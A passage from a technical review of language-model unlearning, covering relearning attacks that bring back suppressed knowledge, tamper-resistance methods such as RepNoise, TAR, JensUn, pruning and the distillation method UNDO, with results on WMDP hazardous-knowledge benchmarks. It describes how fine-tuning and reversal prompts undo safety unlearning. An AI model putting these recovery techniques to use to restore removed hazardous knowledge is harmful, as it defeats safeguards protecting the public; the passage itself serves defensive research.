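This looks like the opposite of the result for Llama 3, where retraining on some facts revived others. The difference is probably in what the models had unlearned. Llama had unlearned hundreds of facts by the same method, so retraining on some of them could undo whatever was suppressing the rest. The small transformer had only one suppressed sentence, and the background text contained nothing that the edit had suppressed, so training on it did not require reversing the edit. This is mildly reassuring for someone who wants to delete one person's record, since ordinary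 later fine-tuning may leave the record hidden. It offers no protection against someone who already knows part of the record and trains the model on it.

### Methods that aim to resist relearning

Some methods are designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. RepNoise (Rosati et al., 2024) adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material, so that later training has less to build on. Deeb and Roger took a RepNoise model provided by its developers, split the developers' dataset into parts with little overlap, and ran their usual test with many more learning rates and training lengths. Accuracy returned to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model.

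According to its developers, tampering attack resistance (TAR), another method from 2024, performs poorly against parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, which train only a small number of added weights. A defence that works against one training method can therefore fail against another.

The longer search matters because a method can slow relearning without removing any knowledge. Suppose a method makes the gradient for harmful examples ten times smaller. With plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, relearning would take about ten times as many steps, and a researcher who stopped early would conclude that the knowledge was gone. Raising the learning rate tenfold cancels the effect. Lion, the optimiser Deeb and Roger used, doesn't need this change, because it uses only the sign of each averaged gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. A test of resistance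 therefore has to vary the learning rate, the number of steps, the optimiser and the set of weights that can change. Otherwise it may only measure resistance to the settings the defender anticipated.

A method that only makes relearning harder can still be useful. If users reach a model only through a company's servers and can't train it, hiding the knowledge well enough to withstand jailbreaks might be sufficient. Deeb and Roger accept that removal is a stronger property than safety requires, but they object that jailbreak resistance is hard to measure, since an untried attack may work. They ask developers to state whether a method is supposed to remove information or make it harder to reach, and to release their models so that others can attack them. For a model with public weights, a method must either remove the knowledge or make relearning it take more effort than any attacker would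 spend.

Other work tries to erase the internal traces that probes detect. Rupa and Andy developed a training method that repeatedly fits a probe for memorised text, then adjusts the model so that the probe stops working. On their small transformer, the probe's accuracy at the deepest layer fell from 1.000 to 0.189 at the mildest setting. In GPT-2 medium (345 million weights), it fell to 0.061 at one layer.

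Those figures do not show complete erasure, because a probe that is right 18.9% of the time on a two-way question reaches 81.1% accuracy when its answers are reversed. For GPT-2 medium, reversing the answers gives 93.9%. In a later revision of the paper, Rupa and Andy report these corrected figures and warn that only the corrected figures describe what an auditor could recover. A model that reliably gives the wrong founding year fails Deeb and Roger's criterion for the same reason.

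Even a probe at chance would be weak evidence about relearning, since Pythia-70M still recited its memorised text after Rupa and Andy deleted the direction that the probe read. A method could therefore reduce every probe to chance while a short training run would still bring the recitation back. Xu and colleagues found one case of forgetting that seemed both targeted and lasting, but only after 50 unlearning requests in a row, and they tried to reverse it only with retain data and unrelated text, not with the forget set.

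## Updates large enough to cause lasting damage

Most relearning results so far follow one short unlearning run, so they can't test the prediction that large updates cause lasting damage. A company that receives deletion requests every week would unlearn repeatedly. Xu and colleagues simulated this with up to 100 requests in a row. Their models recovered at low learning rates, even when they had looked ruined, but not at high ones.

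### Four kinds of forgetting

Let $E(\theta, \mathcal{T})$ be the accuracy of a model with weights $\theta$ on a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, and let $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ be the original weights, the weights after unlearning and the weights after relearning. Xu and colleagues define two drops in accuracy:

$$\Delta_u(\mathcal{T}) = E(\theta_0, \mathcal{T}) - E(\theta_u, \mathcal{T}), \qquad \Delta_r(\mathcal{T}) = E(\theta_0, \mathcal{T}) - E(\theta_r, \mathcal{T}).$$

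Here $\Delta_u$ is what unlearning cost, and $\Delta_r$ is what is still missing after relearning. Forgetting is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on both the forget tasks $\mathcal{T}_f$ and the retain tasks $\mathcal{T}_r$, and non-catastrophic if $\Delta_u(\mathcal{T}_r) \approx 0$. It is reversible if $\Delta_r(\mathcal{T}_f) \approx 0$ and irreversible if $\Delta_r(\mathcal{T}_f)$ stays large. This gives four regimes:

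| | Retain accuracy holds | Both accuracies collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning restores forget accuracy | reversible, non-catastrophic | reversible, catastrophic |
| Relearning doesn't restore it | irreversible, non-catastrophic | irreversible, catastrophic |

Developers want irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, while the wrapper account predicts reversible forgetting unless the update is very large.

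The definitions don't include a threshold for how large a drop has to be. Xu and colleagues write that precise thresholds are hard to set because they depend on the method and the task. Reversibility also depends on the data used for relearning. The same model may recover when retrained on the forget set but not when retrained on unrelated text, so "irreversible" means only that a particular relearning attempt failed.

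### A hundred requests in a row

The main runs used Yi-6B and the same kind of scientific abstracts and program code as the single-request test. Each request used gradient ascent to unlearn more text, starting from the weights left by the previous request. Afterwards the researchers fine-tuned the model on all the text it had unlearned.

| Learning rate, 100 requests | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Forget accuracy, relearned | Retain accuracy, unlearned | Retain accuracy, relearned |
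|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | – | 65.5% | – |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At $5 \times 10^{-6}$ the unlearned model seemed destroyed. It solved none of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K benchmark, down from 39.6%, and answered five-option common-sense questions no better than chance. After relearning, it solved 39.9% of the word problems and answered 70.2% of the common-sense questions correctly, compared with 73.1% originally.

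Recovery on the word problems is better evidence for a wrapper than recovery in forget accuracy, because the relearning data was the forget set itself and could have taught the text again. Abstracts and code are unlikely to have taught a model to solve word problems from scratch as well as it did before, so the ability probably stayed in the weights. As it did after a single request, gradient ascent seems to have suppressed abilities well beyond the forget set, this time nearly all of them.

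Xu and colleagues varied the relearning data in a run at $6 \times 10^{-6}$, where forget accuracy began at 0.0%. The amounts of data below are relative to the size of the forget set.

| Amount of relearning data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

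Even unrelated text brought back most of the lost accuracy, which again points to hiding and not removal.

Several relearned models did slightly better on the forget set than the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may act as a kind of regularisation that sharpens useful features. A simpler explanation is that the models had just trained on that text, which would also explain why retain accuracy almost never rose above its original level. Fine-tuning the original model on the forget set would tell the two explanations apart.

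The model at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, by contrast, could no longer learn the forget set even when trained on it directly, and it still solved no word problems. It had lost much more than some abstracts: the training had damaged the network so badly that a short run could not rebuild basic language ability, which left the model useless in practice.

The relearning run may explain part of this failure. After six requests at the same learning rate, gradient difference had barely harmed the model, and forget accuracy was still 77.0%. Relearning on the forget set then lowered that accuracy to 61.6% and cut the GSM8K score from 37.8% to 7.3%. Training on a text shouldn't make a model worse at it, so the relearning run was probably too aggressive. A gentler run might have recovered more, although a recovery from 2% to nearly 80% seems unlikely.

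The threshold for lasting damage also varies between models. Unlearning mathematics problems by gradient ascent at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 80.1% to zero after either 6 or 100 requests. Relearning restored the score to 77.8% in the 6-request run but left it at zero in the 100-request run. Yi-6B recovered fully from 100 requests at the same learning rate.

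### Telling the two cases apart in advance

The recoverable and the ruined Yi-6B both had near-zero accuracy before relearning, so their outputs gave little sign of which would recover, but their activations differed. Xu and colleagues averaged the PCA shift, one of their measures from the single-request test, over all layers. They ran each setting four times, with the requests in a different order each time. On forget-set text, the mean shift was 11.5 at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and 133.2 at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, with 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap. Relearning reduced the first shift to 1.4 but left the second at 104.6.

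The measure works as a warning sign within one series of runs, but its values aren't comparable across models. A distance of 31.7 was recoverable in Yi-6B, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct never recovered from a distance of 33.9. The measure can also rank methods wrongly within one model. Gradient ascent moved Llama's activations by 2.6, and forget accuracy recovered to 77.2%. NPO at a much higher learning rate moved them by only 1.3, but forget accuracy recovered to only 43.6%.

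In all of these comparisons, the learning rate alone would have predicted the outcome. The distance would be more useful if it could distinguish runs with the same learning rate, but the Yi-6B series doesn't test this. The series also has no run between $6 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$, so the threshold for that model could lie anywhere in that fivefold range.

### The perturbation argument

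Xu and colleagues explain the threshold with a simplified network of $L$ layers with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$. Unlearning changes each matrix to $W_i + E_i$. Leaving out the non-linear steps, the change in the output is

$$\tilde f(x) - f(x) \approx \sum_{i} W_L \cdots E_i \cdots W_1\,x \;+\; \sum_{i<j} W_L \cdots E_j \cdots E_i \cdots W_1\,x \;+\; \cdots$$

Each term in the first sum contains the change to one layer. Terms in the second sum combine the changes to two layers, and later sums combine more. If the changes are small or confined to a few layers, the first sum dominates and the features in most layers survive. The combined terms dominate when the changes are large and spread over many layers.

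The argument also explains how a small change can ruin accuracy. Suppose the correct token usually has a score of 10 in the final layer and some junk token has 8. Adding 3 to the junk token's score on every input makes most answers wrong, even though every earlier layer works as before.

Some arithmetic shows how quickly the combined terms grow. If each layer's change is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that layer's normal effect, the total change is at most

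$$(1+\varepsilon)^L - 1$$

times the normal output. With 32 layers and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this is 0.37, of which the first sum contributes 0.32. With $\varepsilon = 10\%$ it is about 20, and the first sum contributes only 3.2. Compounding therefore starts to matter when $\varepsilon L$ is around 1, which at least makes a fairly sudden transition plausible.

But this mostly restates the threshold without explaining it. The expansion describes how far the output moves, not whether further training can move it back. RMU adds a junk vector that disturbs every later layer, yet subtracting a single direction reversed much of the damage, so large changes in activations can be easy to undo. Xu and colleagues also don't measure the $E_i$. They assume these grow with the learning rate and the number of requests, the two settings that already separated the recoverable runs from the others.

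The argument suggests an experiment comparing how well relearning reverses changes made in one layer with how well it reverses changes of equal total size spread across all layers. Without evidence of this kind, it is hard to disagree with *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) that the mechanism behind relearning is still poorly understood.

### How far the weights move, and which ones

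Measuring the distance between the weights before and after unlearning is a more direct test of update size. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch as a true control. They made a classifier unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. The control model, which had never seen those pictures, classified just under half of them correctly, both before and after further training on the retain set. Several unlearning methods also left accuracy near 50%, but training on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100%.

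The methods that resisted relearning better had generally moved the weights farther from their original values. Siddiqui and colleagues then built methods that do this deliberately. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes the noisy model on the retain set. These methods resisted relearning much better, but the most resistant ones also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

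Distance is an incomplete explanation, since random noise can move the weights a long way and simply break the model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that what matters is which weights move. For a weight $W_{ij}$ that multiplies input $j$ of a layer, they compute

$$\mathcal{F}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j + \epsilon},$$

where $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ measure how active that input is on forget text and on retain text, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Swapping the two activities gives $\mathcal{R}_{ij}$, the importance for retain text. Their score is the cosine similarity of the squared weight changes with $\mathcal{F}$, minus their similarity with $\mathcal{R}$.

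They compared their score and distance with how much forgotten material came back in 30 unlearned language models. The rank correlation was −0.78 for their score and −0.36 for distance. Without the models made with their own unlearning method, it was −0.74 and −0.10. However, the score is almost the same for every ordinary gradient-based method, so it mainly separates those methods from pruning.

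Their reasoning is useful even if the score is not. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ contains the activity of input $j$ as a factor, so if that input is inactive on the relearning text, the weight barely changes and keeps the change made by unlearning. Chen and colleagues point out that this protection weakens when an attacker also has some of the forget data.

### One case of lasting, targeted forgetting

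Xu and colleagues describe only one result as seemingly irreversible and non-catastrophic. They combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a method that estimates which weights influence the forget set most and updates mainly those. After 50 unlearning requests at a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-5}$, Yi-6B's forget accuracy had dropped from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on an equal amount of unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. In another run at half that learning rate, relearning on half of the retain set raised forget accuracy from 37.8% to 46.9%. Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3-8B gave similar results with unrelated text.

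These results do differ from those for plain gradient ascent, after which unrelated text brought back 65.7% accuracy. But Xu and colleagues never relearned these models on any of the forget set, although in their own comparison 10% of it did more than an equal amount of unrelated text six times over. WAGLE picks out weights that matter for the forget set, and by Chen and colleagues' reasoning, unrelated text is least able to move those weights. A selective gate would therefore pass this test as well as true removal would.

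The forgetting is also less clean than its label suggests. Retain accuracy fell from 65.5% to 51.4%, which is hard to call approximately zero loss. A model that had never seen these abstracts would probably still predict much of their text, as it would for any abstract. This model's accuracy is only 27.8% on them but 51.4% on similar material, which suggests that it treats the forgotten text differently. By Deeb and Roger's criterion, that difference is a trace of the information.

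### Later claims of lasting removal

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, tested their method, JensUn, in a way that comes closer to settling the matter. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions and to keep its original predictions elsewhere. For both aims it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that can't exceed a fixed maximum. If $q$ is the probability the model gives to the refusal token, the total size of the gradient on the output scores is

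$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q},$$

compared with $2(1-q)$ for the ordinary prediction loss. At $q = 0.001$, these are about 0.007 and 2. The forget loss therefore starts with gentle updates, while the usual loss starts with its largest ones and can damage the model before the retain term has any effect.

The forget set had 100 questions about five little-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars, that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct knew from pretraining. An answer counted as known if the model got any of several rewordings right. Accuracy by this measure fell from 76% to 0%, and the model's general answers stayed almost as good as before. Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retain set:

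| Method | Forget accuracy after relearning, 200 unlearning steps | Forget accuracy after relearning, 400 unlearning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 53% | 53% |
| RMU | 24% | 23% |
| JensUn | 23% | 3% |

The extra 200 steps didn't help the other methods. They made JensUn's forgetting last much better, although accuracy had already reached zero after the first 200 steps. It is unclear what the later steps changed, because the forget gradient shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to its refusal.

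They also relearned on the forget questions from two topics and tested the other three. Accuracy on the tested topics reached 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. For the Salem witch trials, relearning up to 10 of the 20 questions brought back at most one of the remaining answers. In similar tests by Deeb and Roger, at least 88% of the accuracy on pretrained facts came back. The low recovery in the first experiment is the best evidence against the prediction that unlearned pretraining knowledge will return, but the model may have hidden each answer separately, and the experiment used only 100 facts and fairly small models.

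If the result holds, it also weakens the case that lasting forgetting needs large updates, because Singh and colleagues argue that their loss changes the model less than others do. Where an update leaves the model may matter too. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that ordinary NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights undo the unlearning. Training against the worst such change makes relearning harder.

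Pruning is the other candidate. Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights that matter most for the forget set, and compared the pruned model with one trained without that set. The table shows their results for a one-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU, after relearning on a mix of forget and retain data. The extraction score measures how much of an answer the model can complete when given the start of it.

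| Method | Extraction score, unlearned | Extraction score, relearned | General ability, unlearned | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forget set | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.199 | 0.9 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 | 0.8 |
| Earlier pruning method | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 | 120.6 |
| Chen and colleagues' pruning | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 | 111.5 |

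Their pruned model stayed close to the control even after training on forget data, which is strong evidence of removal. This is consistent with the wrapper account, because pruning deletes weights directly, whereas fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which can settle on a small change. But the model lost about a third of its general ability, and a gentler version that preserved more of it let more of the answers return. Chen and colleagues pruned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, which lowered its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9% and its score on general exam questions from 78.8% to 66.8%. Relearning didn't raise the cybersecurity score, but they tested this only with retain data.

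## Unlearning by matching outputs, and by distillation

Knowledge might survive unlearning only because most unlearning losses give the model a poor target. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by training a model to match the outputs of an oracle model that had never seen the unwanted material. A model that matched the oracle perfectly would be ideally unlearned, judging by its outputs.

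### Copying an oracle

In this kind of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and not just from the token that comes next in the text. If $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student, the loss is their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{y} \pi_T(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right].$$

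The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the loss is zero only when the two models agree.

In the language setting, Lee and colleagues pretrained a 100-million-parameter reference model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, the language to be forgotten. The oracle had the same architecture but was trained only on the English. In the arithmetic setting, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on English text mixed with problems in all four operations, written as equations and as word problems. Unlearning should remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. In the oracle's data, more English text replaced the multiplication and division problems.

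They then trained two students to copy each oracle, on the same kind of text used in the reference model's pretraining. This text included Korean, so both students learned to predict the next word of a Korean passage as badly as the oracle does. Both ended up with a divergence from the oracle close to zero.

| Model | Starting weights | Training | Relearning the unwanted skill |
|---|---|---|---|
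| Oracle | random | text without the unwanted skill | slow |
| Reference student | pretrained on everything | the oracle's predictions | fast |
| Random student | random | the oracle's predictions | about as slow as the oracle |

To measure relearning, they trained all three models on the unwanted material for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$. They judged each model by the best result any rate had reached by a given step. In the language setting, 500 steps came to about eight million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text in pretraining. The reference student relearned much faster than the other two models in both settings and at every learning rate.

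Because the two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, the reference student's advantage must come from its pretraining. That student had also trained for longer in total, so it might learn anything new a little faster. Training both students on a third language that neither had seen would test for this.

Copying the oracle was also a much bigger update than ordinary unlearning. The arithmetic students trained for 1,000 steps at a learning rate that started at $7 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with $4 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining. If the optimiser was AdamW, as it was in pretraining, each weight could move by up to about 0.4 after learning-rate decay, compared with 0.025 for the longest RMU run compared earlier.

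This result goes beyond the argument from fine-tuning, which assumed a low learning rate and little data. It also weakens the prediction that large updates overwrite old knowledge. Xu and colleagues ruined models with large updates, but they used gradient ascent with no retain term. When training has a clear target and preserves the model's other abilities, at least part of the old skill seems able to survive long training at a high learning rate.

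### Why the student doesn't inherit the capability

The wrapper account explains both students. The reference student starts with the old capability $f$, and it can match the oracle by learning a $g$ that turns the result of $f$ into the oracle's poor guesses. Once $g$ works, the loss is near zero and there is almost no gradient left to remove $f$. The random student starts without $f$, and its training only rewards it for producing the final outputs. The team's LessWrong post, also called *distillation robustifies unlearning*, compares this to students who won't learn algebra from a teacher who pretends not to know it.

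Deeb and Roger's criterion for removal makes this more precise. Suppose a student starts from random weights and trains on texts $X$ with the teacher's outputs $T(X)$. Its final weights $\theta_S$ depend only on these and on chance, so for any fact $Y$,

$$I(\theta_S; Y) \le I\big(X, T(X);\, Y\big).$$

If the texts and the outputs contain no information about the fact, neither do the student's weights. For the reference student, the right-hand side must also include its starting weights, which do contain the fact, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that its final weights lack it.

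The texts in these experiments included Korean, which the random student received as input but was not trained to predict. The inequality doesn't rule out that the student learned something from the Korean text, but it probably learned very little, since it relearned about as slowly as the oracle.

The inequality also shows that distillation should fail to remove a capability when the wrapper lets information about it through to the outputs. A student that copied the earlier counting model, whose wrapper adds one to the number of a's, would have to learn to count a's. Similarly, a teacher whose wrong dates depend on the true ones would pass on information about the true dates.

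Partial suppression is a less obvious problem, as the toy model with one gate illustrates. A student trained to copy the unlearned model's outputs might store the values as ±0.2, instead of ±2, behind an open gate. If someone retrains only the student's gate, at the step size used for the original model, the outputs take about 640 steps to return to ±1.86, compared with five for the original. But the student still has the right signs, and a step size 100 times larger restores its outputs in five steps too. Such a student is harder to retrain only for someone who doesn't try higher learning rates, so the range of rates that Lee and colleagues tried matters.

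### Unlearned models as teachers

Anyone who already had an oracle wouldn't need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues instead used a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning as the teacher. They distilled it into a randomly initialised student of the same size, a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill.

They tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over the vocabulary on forget-set text. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4. Assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 12.45, so the teacher's predictions for Korean contained almost no information.

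Gradient difference raised the loss on Korean to more than 30, so the teacher typically gave the correct token a probability below one in ten trillion. Avoidance this strong fails Deeb and Roger's criterion. But the distillation loss weights each token by the teacher's probability, so failing to copy this avoidance exactly adds almost nothing to the student's loss. Distillation may therefore remove a flaw that would matter in the teacher's own weights.

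The distilled student resisted relearning better than the unlearned model for every combination of method and setting, and in some cases it was close to a model pretrained on filtered data. The test was harsh, and even the oracle reportedly reached about 50% on multiplication and division after relearning.

The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic. The student was still more robust than the RMU model itself, but less impressive than the students of the other two methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the teacher:

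| Arithmetic model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| After MaxEnt | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| After RMU | 61.5% | 6.8% |

RMU had done much more damage to the skill the model was supposed to keep, and had suppressed the unwanted skill less. RMU may also leave more traces in the outputs, since its loss does little to erase what distinguishes one text from another. This is one comparison on one task, so it doesn't show that RMU generally produces poor teachers.

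The team's post also describes a failure. They made a small TinyStories model unlearn how to write stories involving trees and distilled it into a small student, but the student easily relearned the skill. Stories with and without trees are very similar, so a teacher's predictions for ordinary stories may contain much of what a student needs to write about trees, whereas English contains far less information about Korean. The dangerous knowledge that developers most want to remove probably falls between these cases, because biology that helps with weapons overlaps with ordinary biology.

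Prompting can also produce the teacher for distillation. *DUET* (2026) uses a prompt prefix to make a model withhold unwanted content, then distils this behaviour into a model's weights. On 500 questions, the prefix lowered a score for unwanted content from 40.0 to 4.5, but a prompt designed to reverse the effect raised it to 37.6. The distilled model's score stayed low under the same attack. This attack used only prompts, so it doesn't show whether the distilled model would resist relearning.

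### UNDO

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues looked for something between ordinary unlearning and a complete restart, and propose a method called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

1. Unlearn. Apply an ordinary method, such as MaxEnt, to get a suppressed model with weights $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$. This model is the teacher.
2. Add noise. Make a damaged copy of the suppressed model, which becomes the student.
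3. Distil. Train the damaged copy on the teacher's outputs until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has seen the pretraining data once.

The weights of the damaged copy are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network and $\beta$ sets its strength. At $\alpha = 0$ the copy is identical to the teacher, so there is nothing to distil and the result is ordinary unlearning. At $\alpha = 1$, with $\beta = 1$, the copy is a new random network, and the method becomes Unlearn-and-Distill. Values in between shrink every weight and add some noise. For example, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.02 plus noise, which in the feed-forward matrices of the 100-million-weight model is smaller than 0.004.

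In this example the noise is minor next to the shrinking. Lee and colleagues likewise found that $\alpha$ mattered much more than $\beta$, and that setting $\beta$ to zero could also work. This is surprising, because shrinking alone removes no information. Dividing every weight by $1-\alpha$ would restore the suppressed model exactly. When $\beta = 0$, any removal has to happen during distillation, as the student rebuilds its abilities from outputs that show only the wanted ones. Distillation could in principle scale the weights back up and restore the unwanted skill too, but students with a larger $\alpha$ relearned that skill more slowly, which suggests that this mostly doesn't happen.

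To compare settings, Lee and colleagues put each model on a scale between unlearning alone and filtering. If $P$ is performance on the unwanted skill after relearning, then

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

Suppose relearning brings an unlearned model to 80% on multiplication and a filtered one to 50%. An UNDO model that reaches 65% then has a robustness of 0.5.

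In the language setting, robustness and compute rose roughly in line with $\alpha$, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. In arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55 to help meaningfully. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much compute. RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model to withstand small changes to its weights, lost much of their effect after 500 steps of relearning.

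UNDO also needs very few labels. Perfect filtering requires someone to label every document as part of the unwanted subject or not. Lee and colleagues say UNDO needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because only the unlearning step uses them. The distillation step uses a great deal of text, but it can be unlabelled. In the language setting, MaxEnt ran for 100 steps on batches of four passages, so a few hundred Korean passages were enough.

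A commenter on the LessWrong post, apparently Fabien Roger, called the results underwhelming because reaching a robustness of 0.5 took around 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch. He had hoped for near-perfect robustness with around 1% of that compute, and he suspects that adding noise only to well-chosen weights could get closer to this.

The percentages may not carry over to larger models. The team was surprised that full distillation took about as much compute as pretraining on filtered data, and suggests that it may have trained the original models too briefly. The losses support this, since the 100-million-weight model had a loss of 4.9 on English before unlearning, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.7% for the correct token. The compute needed to rebuild such a weak model may be a poor guide to the compute needed to rebuild a good one.

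### A test on hazardous knowledge

The largest model Lee and colleagues tested was Gemma-2-2B, which they evaluated on WMDP. They found the benchmark's own texts hard to use because the forget and retain texts differ in many ways unrelated to danger. A method can learn to tell them apart by those differences and then fail on the test questions. They therefore had another model write questions and answers from the texts, and used those for unlearning.

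UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to seven kinds of relearning attack in biosecurity and cybersecurity. But its accuracy on general exam questions was 4.88% lower on average, and other robust methods had a similar trade-off between resistance and accuracy. UNDO was among the best methods for biosecurity but only competitive for cybersecurity, whereas it had clearly outperformed the other methods in the language and arithmetic settings.

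Lee and colleagues blame a lack of compute. They used $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, because the model didn't recover from more damage:

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy on general exam questions after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At $\alpha = 0.6$, the value used in the smaller experiments, the model did no better than guessing among four options. In those experiments, recovering from this much damage took about 35% of the pretraining text in the language setting and 20% in arithmetic. Gemma-2-2B was trained on two trillion tokens, so the same shares would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. The distillation run used 300 million.

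The explanation is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis until someone runs the method at that scale. The WMDP result shows that a mild version of UNDO gives some protection, but not whether a model people would use could reach the near-perfect robustness of the small models, or what that would require.

### Compared with filtering the data

Roger also asked whether distilling an unlearned teacher differs from filtering. As he understands RMU, the model produces noise when a text looks harmful and otherwise behaves normally. Distilling it would then be an indirect way of using the model as a classifier. A developer could instead label a little data, train a classifier on it and use that to skip the harmful text, so distillation would lose most of its advantage in labelling.

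Addie Foote, one of the paper's main contributors, replied that a teacher's predictions can reveal unwanted knowledge even on harmless text. Suppose a company has data centres in two places and the developer wants a model to forget one of them. Filtering removes every sentence about that place but leaves a harmless sentence that ends with the name of the other. When the teacher predicts that last word, it gives a high probability to both places, so a student that copies these probabilities also learns the place that was filtered out.

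There is some evidence for this kind of leak. In a preliminary experiment with TinyStories, the team filtered the distillation text but left the teacher as it was, and the student still did well on the unwanted material. The same procedure worked in the language setting, where the two kinds of text have little in common. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) analyses a case simple enough to solve exactly. If a teacher is a single matrix $W$ that turns an input into scores, and a student sees the scores $Z$ for a set of inputs whose matrix $X$ is invertible, then

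$$Z = WX \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = ZX^{-1}.$$

The student recovers the teacher's weights, and with them everything the teacher has memorised, including items the student was never shown. Nobody can recover a transformer's weights from its outputs this easily, but the example shows why removing the unwanted texts from the distillation data isn't enough and the teacher has to change as well.

Roger accepts the point about unchanged teachers but doubts that unlearning fixes it. If RMU leaves a model's predictions on harmless text almost unchanged, any information in those predictions still passes to the student. He was only about 60% confident, and the team hadn't run the experiment that would settle it.

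The team also argues that unlearning lets a developer check the model's behaviour and adjust it before spending compute on distillation, whereas the effects of filtering show only after the whole pretraining run. Roger points out that this advantage is limited, because a teacher that refuses to help with a weapon in a conversation may still predict the relevant pretraining text well. The developer would have to test the teacher on that text too.

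Filtering has improved. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. With token filtering, the largest models in that study needed over 7,000 times as much compute to reach a given loss on the unwanted subject as they would have on unfiltered data, compared with around 30 times with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. Distillation is therefore likely to have to match a higher standard at larger scales, but the evidence for it comes from small models.

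*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another change to pretraining, selective gradient masking, which steers knowledge of the unwanted subject into designated weights so that developers can remove it later. In tests with two languages and with biology articles from Wikipedia, the method kept more of the wanted abilities than filtering did for the same amount of forgetting, and it withstood adversarial fine-tuning. It uses more compute. The developer also has to choose the subject before pretraining begins, so distillation is more useful for a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model.

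### Does robust unlearning have to be expensive?

Bruce W. Lee, first author of the distillation paper, draws a stronger conclusion in a later personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He suspects that no low-compute method of robust unlearning will ever work on an ordinary network, because the network doesn't store its capabilities in separate parts. The weights that produce an unwanted ability also support many others, so removing it means damaging the network and rebuilding it. He thinks robust removal requires enough damage, but that this doesn't guarantee it.

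Oracle matching only partly supports this. It shows that training on outputs can leave a capability in place even when the outputs are perfect, but not that every method must do so. JensUn and the pruning by Chen and colleagues both made knowledge hard to recover, and neither rebuilt the network. The pruning also damaged general ability, however, which fits Lee's view. The hundred facts in the JensUn test may also be easier to isolate than a language, which involves a large part of the network.

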